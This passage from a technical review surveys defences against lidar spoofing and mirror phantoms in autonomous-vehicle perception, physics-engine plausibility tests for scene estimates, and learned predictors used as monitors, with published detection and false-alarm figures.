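Without CARLO, more than 95% of the strongest attacks made the detector report a fake vehicle. With it, the average success rate was about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of CARLO's alarms were correct, and the false alarms were all for real vehicles at least 40 metres away. CARLO also removed some accidental errors, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

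The precision figure would be lower on an ordinary road, because the test data contained so many fake vehicles. If every frame held one fake vehicle and CARLO caught 95% of them, a precision of 99.5% would mean about five false alarms per 1,000 frames, or one every 20 seconds at ten frames per second. On a road without attackers, nearly all alarms would be false or concern accidental ghosts.

Hau and colleagues say that CARLO works poorly for pedestrians and cyclists because it relies on large boxes and dense returns. Their monitor, Shadow-Catcher, checks shadows instead. They marked shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found one for 597 of 607 objects. Most of the other 10 stood directly in front of something else, such as a person in front of a parked car.

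Shadow-Catcher calculates where an object's shadow should be and looks for returns within 20 centimetres of the ground there. A return counts for more if it lies close behind the object or near the shadow's centre line. Its weight falls with distance from the object as 2^(−u/α), where u is that distance as a fraction of the shadow's length and α sets the rate of decay. A similar factor applies to distance from the centre line. The monitor averages the weights, rescales the result to a range from 0 to 1 and treats the shadow as abnormal above 0.2. Because the score is an average, a single stray return close behind a real object can exceed the threshold. A further step therefore checks the number and density of the clusters of returns in the shadow.

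The monitor detected 94% of fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. It also found abnormal shadows behind 6.9% of real objects, often because a taller object behind them returned pulses from inside the expected shadow. With five real objects in range and ten frames per second, this would cause three or four false alarms per second before the further step. Hau and colleagues limit the method to about 10 metres because, beyond that distance, an attacker can imitate a pedestrian and a convincing shadow with 200 false points.

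### Checking motion as well as geometry

Line-of-sight checks ignore an object's history. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, a monitor that uses the previous 20 frames to check the present one. Its neural network divides the ground into cells and predicts each cell's present class from those frames. If most of the cells under a reported car are predicted to be something other than "vehicle", the monitor flags the car.

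This caught more than 98% of fake cars but only 57% or 47% of fake pedestrians, depending on the detector. It also caught 95% of fake cyclists with one of the detectors, but a check that requires a majority of the area to match would probably flag most real cyclists too, because the forecast matched only about 1% to 10% of the area of reported cyclists in unaltered recordings.

Each fake appeared in a single frame, which made it easy to distinguish from an object already seen in earlier frames. A fake that lasted longer would build up a history, and You et al. left that case for later work. A real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has no history, so the check needs a model of visibility to avoid a false alarm.

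PercepGuard, presented in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), addresses a different error, the misclassification of a real object. A recurrent neural network predicts an object's class from the position and shape of its bounding boxes over time, and the monitor raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the detector's class. In Tempe, such a check might have flagged the label "vehicle" for the woman crossing the road at walking pace, but only if the software had kept her tracking history.

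| Monitor | Evidence | Errors caught | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | free space and penetration | about 95% of fake cars | at most 0.5% of alarms | 8.5 ms per vehicle |
| Shadow-Catcher | shadow near the ground | 94% of fake objects | 6.9% of real objects | 3–21 ms per object |
| 3D-TC2 | forecast from earlier frames | 98% of fake cars, about half of fake pedestrians | no separate figure | 24 ms per frame |
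| PercepGuard | movement compared with class | up to 99% of wrong classes | up to 5% of correct tracks | no figure |

In trials with real vehicles, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 cases in which an attack changed an object's class. In the two it missed, both cars were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for the pedestrian the detector reported. The network also depends on suitable training data. When Man and colleagues trained it in a simulator and tested it on real recordings, it raised false alarms on 17% of correct tracks.

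In later tests, the early monitors did not match their earlier rates of 95% and 98%. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares clusters of lidar points across successive frames, without relying on the detector's boxes. It caught more than 85% of fakes with fewer than 10% false positives across several kinds of attack, outperforming both CARLO and 3D-TC2. PercepGuard is designed only to catch wrong classes, whereas *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) addresses attacks on object tracking, which falsify an object's reported movement.

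### Glass, fences, rain and dark surfaces

All three line-of-sight checks assume that solid objects are opaque and reflect enough light for the sensor to detect. Ordinary streets contain many exceptions:

| Condition | What the lidar records | Penetration and free-space checks | Shadow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass bus shelter | many returns from behind the glass | mistake a real object for a ghost | finds little or no shadow |
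| Wire fence | mostly returns from behind the fence | mistake a real object for a ghost | finds little or no shadow |
| Flat mirror | a copy of a real object behind the mirror | accept the copy | accepts the copy |
| Rain and wet road | returns from drops, few from the road | have fewer pulses to work with | mistakes wet road for a shadow |
| Very dark car | few returns or none | have no evidence | finds a shadow, as it should |

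A fixed threshold can fail badly on a wire fence. If the wires are 3 millimetres thick and 5 centimetres apart in both directions, the open share of the fence's area is (47/50)², or 88%. Nearly the same share of pulses passes through the fake car with 200 points, so a threshold that catches the car could also flag the fence. Exempting fences by class would prevent this false alarm, but the monitor would then also accept a ghost that the detector labels as a fence. A fence also does little to explain why a pedestrian behind it is missing from the detections, since most lidar pulses pass through it.

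When a lidar pulse returns from a raindrop, it shows free space only as far as the drop and provides no evidence about objects farther away. A wet road also reflects much of the light forwards, away from the sensor, which leaves gaps in the ground returns. A ghost reported in front of such a gap appears to have a shadow. Hau and colleagues found that most of the ghosts they missed stood where the lidar had already failed to measure the ground. In the reverse check, a gap caused by a puddle could suggest a hidden obstacle.

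A very dark car can absorb so much light that the lidar receives no return from its bodywork. A monitor that treated those directions as free would wrongly rule out the car, so a missing return must count as no evidence. The car still blocks the road behind it, and the resulting gap in returns from the road can reveal it. But dark asphalt can leave a similar gap, so the monitor cannot identify a car from the gap alone.

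### Mirrors and the return from behind a wall

A mirror defeats the early checks. A pulse bounces off it to a real vehicle and comes back by the same route. The lidar measures the total path length and places the vehicle straight ahead, behind the mirror. This phantom has a vehicle's shape and many returns, and no pulses come back from behind it because none travelled there.

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested older defences on real recordings of such phantoms. CARLO and ADoPT missed all 191 of them, and Shadow-Catcher could not separate them from real vehicles. In 20 simulated drives without a defence, the car stopped for a phantom in its lane every time. In five further drives, a following car hit it from behind each time.

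MirrorGuard applies the line-of-sight constraint to the mirror itself. An opaque board stands between the sensor and the phantom, so no direct return can come from behind the board. The phantom's dimness is further evidence. Its light reflects off the mirror twice, so if the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light each time, the return has only ρ² of the strength it would otherwise have. In the recordings, phantoms were about 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as their surroundings at the same range.

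The program looks for large flat surfaces, finds structures that seem to lie behind them and waits for at least four scans to confirm a phantom. It then deletes the phantom's points before any detector receives them. On nine real recordings, it removed 96.3% of the phantom's returns, and 98.3% of the returns it removed belonged to a phantom. It kept 99.99% of the other returns and took 59 milliseconds per scan on average. Without the additional evidence, the geometric test, which checks whether a return lies in the mirror's direction, reached a precision of only 58%.

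This result is strong, but the recordings come from one site and one sensor, with the car moving at about 8 km/h. The method also assumes a flat, stationary mirror and a single reflection. In the simulated drives, waiting for confirmation meant that returns from suspicious directions reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after their scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A real pedestrian in one of those directions would therefore appear 0.6 seconds late.

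Recognising ghosts caused by ordinary glass may require a sensor that outputs more than a point cloud. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) presents a dataset for recognising ghosts from glass and other reflective surfaces. For each pulse, the dataset records how the strength of the returning light varies over time, and it labels every peak as an object, glass, a ghost or noise. Commercial lidars typically reduce this signal to points and discard the rest, so a monitor that receives only the points cannot use the full signal.

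### A learned detector for camera images

Cameras also depend on straight lines of sight, but they do not measure distance, so they cannot show directly that a place is empty. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, February 2026) instead trains a network to recognise inconsistent images. The network compares two successive frames from three cameras with overlapping views, and decides whether the images are normal or show blur, coloured stripes or false objects caused by an attack.

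AD2 classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. It has only 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample. However, the training and test data contained the same three attacks, and all the images came from the CARLA simulator. An older detector designed for image classification reached 98.1% on the same test, so recognising what each disturbance looks like may be much of the task. The result is therefore weak evidence that AD2 would detect an unfamiliar inconsistency.

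The perfect score does not rule out false alarms. The test included 1,780 normal samples, all from one simulated route. Even if these samples were independent, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.17%, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. AD2 also does not replace line-of-sight checks, because it evaluates whole images and cannot identify which reported object is false.

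### Accidental errors and adversaries

A check's detection rate on accidental errors may not hold under attack. When a detector mistakes a flower bed for a vehicle, the cause is unrelated to the monitor, so a check that catches 95% of a representative sample of such errors should miss about 5% of similar errors in the future. An adversary can search for errors that the check misses.

For accidental errors, the important quantity is how often the check accepts a false scene, but an attacker who knows the check may need only one false scene that they can produce and the check will accept. This attacker can also use any attack that ignores the check, so knowing the check cannot make their best attack weaker. The detection rate measured on attacks not designed against the check is therefore an upper bound on the detection rate against an informed attacker with the same abilities.

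Tests support this argument. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) found that CARLO performed close to random guessing when false data respected occlusion. Man and colleagues found that the basic version of PercepGuard caught fewer attacks when they were designed to evade it. AD2's figures may not hold against such attacks either, because Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector.

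An attack can also corrupt the lidar data that the monitor checks objects against. When the detector makes an accidental error, the raw lidar data is usually still reliable, so a disagreement between the two suggests that the scene state is wrong. If some returns are false, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that interference can even randomise the whole point cloud, making false points statistically indistinguishable from real ones within the point cloud. Real objects may then fail the checks along with the ghosts, and a system that deletes every object that fails could remove a real pedestrian from the scene state.

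Keeping a check secret offers little lasting protection, so the check has to rely on something an attacker physically cannot do. Shadow-Catcher relies on the attacker being unable to add as many false points as the lidar measures. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence would be viable if the attacker could match the sensor's density of points. An attacker would need more points to match a lidar with more beams, and could add more with better equipment, so the 10-metre range holds only for the sensor and attackers they considered.

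## Using a physics engine as the reference

Suppose a perception system reports a book lying on a table with more than half of its length beyond the edge. The book touches the table, overlaps nothing and blocks the sensor's view as a solid object should, so it passes the checks for support, overlap and line of sight, but a real book in that position would fall. An engineer could write a rule for balance, but the rule gets complicated if other objects lean on the book or weigh it down. A physics engine handles all these cases with the same equations of motion and contact. A monitor can therefore simulate the scene state in an engine and compare the result with what the perception system reports.

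### Test bed or reference

Simulators have two roles in this field. One is as a test bed, where the simulator generates a scene and artificial sensor data, and the engineer compares the perception system's output with the true state, which the simulator stores exactly. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the CARLA simulator in this way to time PerceMon. In this role, the vehicle does not need the simulator on the road.

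A simulator used as the reference runs alongside the perception system during operation. It starts from the reported scene state and has no access to the ground truth. If it is unrealistic, it causes false alarms and missed errors in live operation, whereas an unrealistic test bed gives the engineer a misleading test result.

### Building a simulated copy

The procedure has five steps:

1. Place a body in the engine for each object in the scene state, with its reported position, orientation and velocity, and add fixed surroundings such as the floor.
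2. Give each body a shape, a mass and a friction coefficient.
3. Advance the simulation in small time steps.
4. Compare the result with the scene state or with new sensor data.
5. Update the copy when the next report arrives.

Most of the guesswork is in step 2, because a scene state contains boxes and classes but no masses or friction. In *Imagination-enabled Robot Perception*, Mania, Kenfack and colleagues (2021) avoided much of this guesswork by assuming the robot already has detailed models of almost everything around it. Their system ran on a PR2, a mobile research robot, in a kitchen laboratory. It used Unreal Engine 4, a game engine that simulates physics and renders realistic images. For each object the robot recognised, the system inserted a stored 3D model at the estimated position. It also copied the robot's joint positions so that the simulated camera had the same view as the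 real one. A matching step compared new detections with known objects to decide whether to add, move or remove a simulated body. Assuming known objects is reasonable in a kitchen or a shop, but not on a street.

Even a detailed 3D model does not guarantee accurate contact, because engines usually compute collisions with simpler shapes. *φ-Scene* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a program that reconstructs 3D scenes from single photographs and approximates each object by a set of convex pieces. Two objects can overlap before the engine registers a contact where the pieces are smaller than the visible object. Where they are larger, an object stops too early and seems to float, as in one of the paper's examples, where a book hovers slightly above a bowl.

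### The settling test

The settling test applies to objects that the system reports as stationary. The monitor places them in the engine with zero velocity, applies gravity and checks whether they stay where they are.

Yu, Talak and colleagues (2026), in *Picasso*, turn this test into a number, the Scene Plausibility Score. They run the engine for 20 steps of 1/240 second, or 0.083 seconds in total, and calculate

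E = ½mvᵀv + ½ωᵀJω,

where v is an object's velocity and ω its angular velocity at the end of the run. This is the formula for kinetic energy, but every object receives the same nominal mass m of 1 kg and the same moment of inertia J of 1 kg·m². A perfectly stable object scores 0. Yu and colleagues cap the contributions from movement and rotation at 10 joules each, because inaccuracies in the engine can produce extreme values.

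A 1 kg object reported 5 cm above a table is still falling after 0.083 seconds. Its speed is 9.81 × 0.083 = 0.82 m/s, which gives a score of about 0.33 joules. An object reported 1 cm above the table lands after 0.045 seconds and may be at rest by the end of the run:

| Reported height above the table | State after 0.083 s | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | at rest | 0 |
| 1 cm | landed, possibly at rest | close to 0 if it does not bounce |
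| 5 cm | falling at 0.82 m/s | 0.33 J |
| 50 cm | falling at 0.82 m/s | 0.33 J |

The score therefore misses small gaps and cannot distinguish between large ones. An object falls only 3.4 cm in the time available, so every larger gap gets the same score. The score also weights rotation heavily. A solid 1 kg cube with 10 cm sides has a moment of inertia of about 0.0017 kg·m², so the nominal value overstates its rotational energy by a factor of about 600.

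Measuring displacement solves the problem with small gaps, because the object reported 1 cm too high ends up 1 cm lower. Li and colleagues call this measure post-simulation drift. They simulate the scene for 120 frames and record how far each object has moved and turned. They first lift every object slightly so it can settle into contact, then subtract the lift from the result.

If every object comes to rest within the stated accuracy ε of its reported position, the final arrangement is stable and consistent with the report. The report is then not impossible under the earlier definition, provided the engine is right.

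A large displacement is harder to interpret. Suppose a book's centre of mass is actually 5 mm inside the edge of a table, but the system reports it 5 mm outside. In the engine, the book falls 75 cm to the floor, although moving it just over 5 mm would have kept it on the table. To allow for this, the monitor can repeat the simulation from many starting positions within the measurement error. If that error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the book stays on the table in about 31% of the runs, so an alarm would not be justified. If the reported centre of mass is 5 cm outside the edge, the book stays on the table in fewer than one run in a million.

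### Results from Picasso

Picasso repairs scene estimates, and its experiments offer the best evidence on how the score behaves. It takes object shapes and rough poses (positions and orientations) from another network. A general-purpose model that interprets images then lists which objects touch. For each object, Picasso starts with a coarse search that compares about eight million poses with the depth image, then refines the best ones. It rejects any of the 16 best-fitting poses in which the object overlaps a neighbour or the table, enters space that the camera measured as empty, or touches nothing. If all 16 fail, it returns the best-fitting one anyway.

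Yu and colleagues tested the program on 100 images of ten household arrangements, such as stacked pans and Jenga blocks. The initial estimates came from SAM3D, a large model that reconstructs objects from images. For comparison, they also corrected these estimates with GICP, a standard method for aligning clouds of points:

| Method | Mean error in shape and position | Mean penetration score | Scene Plausibility Score |
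|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3D with depth data | 11.5 mm | 5.7 mm | 8.9 |
| SAM3D corrected by GICP | 7.2 mm | 4.3 mm | 8.6 |
| SAM3D corrected by Picasso | 7.8 mm | 3.5 mm | 6.6 |

GICP had a slightly smaller mean error than Picasso, yet its scenes were almost as unstable as the originals. The settling test therefore measures something that mean error does not. If an error of a few millimetres pushes one block into another, the engine forces them apart, but an equal error parallel to the table surface may do no harm.

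The physical constraints contributed less than the design suggests, and most of the improvement came from fitting the objects better to the depth data. On 900 frames from YCB-Video, a dataset of household objects on tables, correcting SAM3D's estimates without the constraints reduced the score (lower is better) from 5.84 to 1.91, and adding the constraints reduced it only to 1.85. Yu and colleagues attribute this modest effect to the small number of candidates that the program checks for violations. In a related test, 72% of the repaired estimates satisfied the constraints, compared with 52% without the check.

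It matters more for a monitor that the score separates correct scenes from incorrect ones, and there is little evidence that it does. When Picasso corrected estimates from CRISP, another network for shapes and poses, the share that counted as observably correct rose from 15% to 55%, but the score barely changed, falling from 9.36 to 8.71. Yu and colleagues also don't report the score for the hand-annotated true arrangements. An engineer would need that score to set an alarm threshold and estimate the false alarm rate.

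The comparison with human judgement is also mixed. Yu and colleagues asked 83 people to rate the stability of reconstructed scenes from 1 to 7. Picasso's corrections raised the average rating from 4.18 to 4.45, while the score for the same scenes fell from 6.12 to 1.51. Yu and colleagues conclude that the score discriminates better than people do. But the engine may also react strongly to small overlaps that people would not notice or would consider harmless. In one of the twelve recordings, the experts rated the uncorrected scenes as clearly more stable, although the corrected ones scored better.

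### Stable scenes that are wrong

A scene can pass the settling test and still be wrong, as an experiment by Li and colleagues showed. Their program places objects one at a time, starting with those that support others, and lets each settle in the engine. A general-purpose model determines from the photograph which object supports which. When Li and colleagues replaced this step with a simple ordering by height, the finished scenes remained stable. Their objects turned by an average of 4.3 degrees in the settling test, compared with 5.1 degrees for the full program. But objects had come to rest on the wrong supports, and the scenes' similarity to the photographs, as measured by a neural network, fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

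The results also support using a physics engine in addition to a simple overlap rule. A version of the program that removed overlaps but skipped the simulation left even less penetration than the full program, but its objects turned by 37 degrees when released.

The result of a settling test also depends on the engine. Li and colleagues had used the simulation in Blender, a 3D graphics program, both to build their scenes and to test them. To rule out that the scenes were stable only in Blender, they repeated the test in PyBullet, the engine that Yu and colleagues used:

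| Program that reconstructed the scenes | Average rotation in Blender | Average rotation in PyBullet |
|---|---|---|
| φ-Scene | 5.1° | 7.0° |
| SAM3D | 86.8° | 52.4° |
| DepR | 53.0° | 70.1° |

φ-Scene remained far ahead, so its stability does not depend on one engine. But SAM3D turned more than DepR in Blender and less in PyBullet. Engines differ in how they compute contact and friction, so an alarm threshold chosen for one may not suit another.

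### Held, hanging and hidden supports

The settling test assumes that the scene state includes everything that holds an object up. Many correct reports violate this assumption:

| Real situation | Result in the engine | Missing information | Error that an exemption could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug in someone's hand | the mug falls | the hand and its grip | a mug reported in mid-air near a hand |
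| A lamp on a cable | the lamp falls | the cable and its fixing | a lamp reported at the wrong height |
| A soap dispenser glued to a wall | it slides down | the glue | a picture of a dispenser mistaken for a real one |
| A shelf with its brackets out of view | the shelf and its contents fall | the brackets | a shelf reported in the wrong place |
| A standing person | the body topples over | the person's active balance | a person reported at an impossible angle |

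Li and colleagues removed objects labelled as lighting from one of their benchmarks because these objects often hang in mid-air. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a monitor has to handle lamps too.

Mania and colleagues give the example of a robot that is looking for milk and detects a carton in an advertisement on the wall. When the system inserts the carton into the simulated kitchen, the carton either collides with the wall or falls to the next surface, so the system rejects the detection. It would also reject a real dispenser glued to the same wall, for the same reason. An engineer can attach such objects to the wall in the simulation, but the monitor then needs other evidence, such as measured depth, to distinguish a real dispenser from a picture of one.

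When an object falls, a more cautious monitor would report that its support is missing instead of rejecting the object. As with the cars on a transporter, the perception system may have detected the object correctly but missed its support.

The settling test doesn't apply to moving objects, and a simple check of height above the road is enough for most parked cars. The test is therefore more useful in kitchens and warehouses, where objects lean on one another and lie in piles, than in ordinary traffic.

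### The prediction test

For moving objects, the monitor can run the simulation to the time of the next frame and compare the predicted state with the reported one. This is most useful when bodies touch or lose contact. If a ball rolls off a table, an engine predicts that it will be about 44 cm lower after 0.3 seconds, but a tracker that assumes constant velocity still places it at table height. An engine cannot predict a pedestrian's decision to stop or turn, so it offers little advantage over a tracker for people who are just walking.

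A single simulation is rarely enough, because small errors in the starting state can lead to very different outcomes. If a ball hits the edge of a box, a difference of a few millimetres may determine which way it bounces. A particle filter handles this uncertainty by running many copies of the scene, called particles, each with slightly different positions and velocities. When a new observation oₜ arrives, the filter calculates how probable it is in each copy:

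p(oₜ | earlier observations) ≈ Σ wₘ p(oₜ | sₘ),

where sₘ is the state of copy m and wₘ is its weight. Copies that match the observation gain weight, and the others lose it. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the total probability. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9.

Suppose a cube moves behind a screen, the screen drops, and the detector finds no cube. Of 1,000 equally weighted copies, 998 contain a cube behind the screen and 2 do not. If the detector misses a visible cube with a probability of 0.001 and reports a ghost with a probability of 0.01, the probability of finding no cube is

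0.998 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.99 = 0.003,

and the surprise is 5.8. Had the cube been there, the surprise would have been close to 0. With a detector that misses 10% of visible cubes, the same empty view would have a surprise of only 2.3, because a missed detection would be an ordinary explanation.

The filter then adapts to the new observation. In the example with the better detector, the two copies without a cube hold about two-thirds of the total weight after one empty frame. The surprise soon drops if the cube stays missing, so a monitor has to record its peak.

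### ADEPT

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes ADEPT, a system that uses this method. A neural network finds the objects in each video frame and reduces large, thin screens to flat boxes and everything else to ellipsoids. These simple shapes let the system follow unfamiliar objects, but it cannot detect when an object changes shape behind a screen. A physics engine then simulates how the objects move next. According to a review that NeurIPS (2019) published alongside the paper, the engine is Bullet, on which PyBullet is based.

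Under ordinary physics, some events are so improbable that every copy in the filter would lose nearly all its weight at once. ADEPT therefore allows a small probability that an object suddenly appears, disappears or changes its velocity. In the cube example, these changes produce the two copies without a cube. They let the filter continue after an impossible event and keep the surprise finite.

Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT with computer-generated videos based on experiments with infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. Each video of an impossible event had at least one closely matched control:

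| Scenario | Impossible event | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Create | an object that was not there before appears from behind a screen | nothing appears, or the object was there from the start |
| Vanish | an object disappears behind a screen | the object remains, or was never there |
| Overturn | a screen rotates through a solid object behind it | the screen stops at the object |
| Discontinuous | an object disappears behind one screen and emerges from another without crossing the gap | there are two identical objects |

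The overturning and discontinuous scenes each had two versions, and two further scenarios brought the total to eight. ADEPT passed a comparison if its highest surprise was greater during the impossible video than during the control. It performed better than chance in all eight scenarios, unlike any of the neural networks without explicit objects. Smith and colleagues report that it distinguished the videos about as often as people did. According to MIT News, the human results came from 60 adults who watched 64 videos and rated their surprise from 0 to 100. Robohub's *Helping machines perceive some laws of physics* adds that ADEPT matched people particularly well when an object moved behind a wall and was gone when the wall came down.

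A monitor could use the same calculation, but the result would mean something different. ADEPT's test videos show impossible events, which the system is supposed to perceive correctly. Solid objects do not vanish on a real street, so high surprise there is evidence that the perception system or the simulation is wrong.

The tests also give ADEPT an advantage that a monitor lacks. *X-VoE* (2023) notes that this type of evaluation relies on relative surprise. ADEPT only has to rank an impossible video above its control, whereas a monitor sees one sequence of events and needs a fixed threshold. A crowded but correct scene may well produce more surprise than a simple scene with a missing object, so ranking matched pairs correctly does not show how many false alarms a fixed threshold would cause. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) similarly objects to tests that add up surprise over large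 areas or long periods, since the total may reflect some other difference between the scenes. A monitor can reduce this problem by calculating surprise separately for each object.

### Simulation as an account of human reasoning

ADEPT builds on a theory, proposed by Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum in 2013, that people reason about everyday physics by running approximate simulations in their heads, much as a physics engine does. They studied this with towers of blocks. A model of a person's judgement randomly varies the blocks' approximate positions many times, simulates each variation and predicts the judgement from the share of towers that collapse. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, describe people's responses as consistent with this "noisy Newton" model, in which the physics is exact and the positions are uncertain. Repeating a settling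 test from many starting positions, as in the example of the book, applies the same idea.

Davis and Marcus nevertheless reject simulation as a general account of physical reasoning. They argue that it is too weak, because people draw many conclusions that a simulation could not reach or could reach only very inefficiently, and too strong, because people make large systematic errors that accurate physics would not produce. They also object that Battaglia and colleagues describe the mental engine as approximate but use a model whose engine is not approximate in that sense.

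The theory's supporters can answer part of this criticism by no longer claiming that the mental simulation is accurate. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, published a year later, describes the mental representation as "approximate and probabilistic, and oversimplified and incomplete in many ways". A simplified engine could make systematic errors similar to those people make. ADEPT moves in this direction with its crude shapes and sudden changes. Neither approach answers the objection about incomplete information, because every simulation run still needs a full starting state.

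The objection about incomplete information also applies to monitors, even though it does not matter to an engineer whether a monitor makes the same mistakes as a person. If someone shakes a closed jar of coffee beans, a rule about closed containers is enough to conclude that the beans stay inside, however the jar moves. A simulation would need the shape and weight of the beans and the exact movement of the hand, and many runs would show only that the beans stayed inside in those runs. Similarly, the persistence rule for a vanished pedestrian needs an upper limit on her speed but not her mass or the friction of her shoes. Simulation is worth the extra assumptions mainly when the answer depends on how several bodies push against one another.

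### The rendering test

In the rendering test, the monitor places a virtual camera in the simulated copy and compares its image with the real camera's image. A wrong class, position or orientation should make the two images differ.

Mania and colleagues tested this method on their kitchen robot by comparing the colours of each real object with those of its simulated counterpart. They used the Hellinger distance between the two colour histograms. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the pixels that have colour i, it is

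d = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)).

The distance d is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for images with no colours in common. If a carton in the camera image is half white and half blue, and the simulated one is 80% white and 20% blue, d is about 0.23. The system rejects the detection if d exceeds a threshold.

The test covered 275 views of scenes with 822 recognised objects. Depending on its settings, the classifier alone was correct in 82.9% to 85.2% of cases, leaving about 120 to 140 errors. Mania and colleagues report that the image comparison rejected a large part of these errors, which raised accuracy. They do not report how many correct detections it also rejected, which determines the false alarm rate. Some errors went unnoticed because the robot saw only the plain back of a package, as when it confused two flavours of iced tea from the same brand. The method also caught many cases where the system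 had estimated an object's orientation back to front, except when the front and back looked alike.

These experiments tested only the image comparison. Mania and colleagues describe the physical check with the milk carton but did not measure how well it works.

Colour histograms are simple, but they ignore where the colours are, so an upside-down carton gives the same histogram as an upright one. A lamp or a shadow can also change the colours of a correctly recognised object. Comparing depth images avoids the dependence on colour and is close to a line-of-sight check. Picasso, for example, renders an object as a depth image and rejects positions in which the object would occupy space that the camera measured as empty.

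### Starting from the estimate under test

Each of the three tests begins with the scene state that it is supposed to check, so errors in the scene state carry over into the simulation. The tests differ in how much independent evidence they add:

| Test | Evidence beyond the initial scene state | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | none, apart from the laws and properties in the engine | a whole scene shifted sideways |
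| Prediction | the next report, from new sensor data but the same detector | an object missing from every report |
| Rendering | the real image | a wrong object of the same colour |

Of the three tests, only the rendering test can reveal an object missing from every report, but it has to compare the whole image to do so. Mania and colleagues compared only regions where the system had already proposed an object.

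Resetting the simulated copy to match each new report can hide slow drift. If a reported position drifts from the real one by 2 cm per frame, the residual is only about 2 cm each time, although the total error reaches a metre after 50 frames. If the monitor never resets the copy, the copy itself drifts away from the real scene. As a compromise, the monitor can correct the copy only partly at each frame and compare reports over several time spans.

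An engineer can make the test circular by estimating unknown properties from the same data the monitor is checking. If a reported box slides farther than the simulation predicts, the monitor can remove the residual by lowering its friction estimate. With enough adjustable masses and friction coefficients, the simulation can reproduce almost any reported motion. The engineer should therefore set bounds on these properties in advance or estimate them from earlier observations.

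Repairing a scene has a similar effect. Mania and colleagues' system can revise its scene repeatedly until the simulated and real images match, and Picasso selects positions that satisfy its constraints. The revised scene may well be better, but passing the same test is no longer independent evidence that it is correct.

### Computing time and current use

The simulation itself can be fast. If one engine step for a small scene takes 0.1 milliseconds, the 20 steps of a settling test take 2 milliseconds. A particle filter needs much more computation because it simulates many copies of the scene. Predicting one frame 0.1 seconds ahead takes 24 steps of 1/240 second, so 1,000 copies need 24,000 steps. At the same assumed speed, one processor core would take 2.4 seconds to produce a result the monitor needs within 0.1 seconds. The engineer would have to use far fewer copies, run them in parallel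 or simulate only objects that are about to touch.

Building the copy can take much longer than running it. On a powerful graphics card, Picasso averaged 4.15 seconds per object on the household scenes, compared with 1.97 seconds without the physical constraints. A single request for the list of touching objects took another 11.7 seconds, and a SAM3D reconstruction took 7.7 seconds. Picasso was faster on YCB-Video, taking about a third of a second with CRISP's estimates. These times may suit a robot that examines a pile before picking something up, but not a car that receives ten frames per second. Using stored 3D models, as Mania and colleagues do, avoids the reconstruction.

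None of these works documents a physics engine checking live scene states in a commercial robot or vehicle. Mania and colleagues' system came closest, because it ran online on a real robot, but only in their laboratory. Yu and colleagues demonstrated Picasso with a small robot arm that had to remove one of three Jenga blocks without disturbing a marker on top. They set the arm's waypoints by hand from the blocks' estimated positions. Li and colleagues worked with still images, and Smith and colleagues with computer-generated videos.

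## Using a learned predictor as the reference

A learned predictor, a neural network trained on recordings to forecast what comes next, doesn't need the shapes, masses and friction coefficients that a physics engine requires. It can also predict the motion of things that are hard to model by hand, such as a cable bending in a robot's grip. But its alarms don't come with a reason. A physics engine can show that a book would fall off the table from its reported position, while a learned predictor only produces a prediction error that is higher than usual.

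### From forecast to alarm

The monitor gives the predictor the most recent observations and measures how far the forecast is from the next observation. It raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold, which engineers usually set from recordings of normal operation.

Forecasting every pixel wastes effort on details such as moving leaves, so many predictors forecast embeddings instead, the vectors that an encoder computes from images. V-JEPA, a video predictor from Meta, works this way. It learns from videos with parts masked out, by predicting the embeddings of the missing parts. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, turned its error into a measure of surprise:

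Sₜ = ‖ẑ − z‖₁

Here ẑ is the embedding predicted for the frames after time t, z is the embedding of the frames that follow, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Unlike the surprise computed with a physics engine, this surprise is a distance, not a probability.

Some predictors also output a standard deviation σ for each number they forecast. A high average σ suggests that the recent inputs are unlike the training data. The monitor can read σ before the next observation arrives, but σ does not measure how well the forecast matches that observation. An error that appears only in the newest frame cannot affect σ until that frame becomes part of the input.

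If both signals come from camera images alone, neither checks the scene state. When a detector loses a pedestrian in plain view, the video still shows her, so the mistake doesn't raise a video predictor's error. To catch the mistake, the predictor has to forecast lists of objects, or the monitor has to run a detector on the forecast images and compare the result with the reported scene state. Most of the experiments below measure errors on images, so they help show whether a predictor is good enough to serve as a reference, but not how many perception errors it would catch.

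### Detecting dropped cables

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a two-armed robot that connects cables in a data centre (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*). A technician steered the robot from more than 7,000 miles away. The main failure was a dropped cable.

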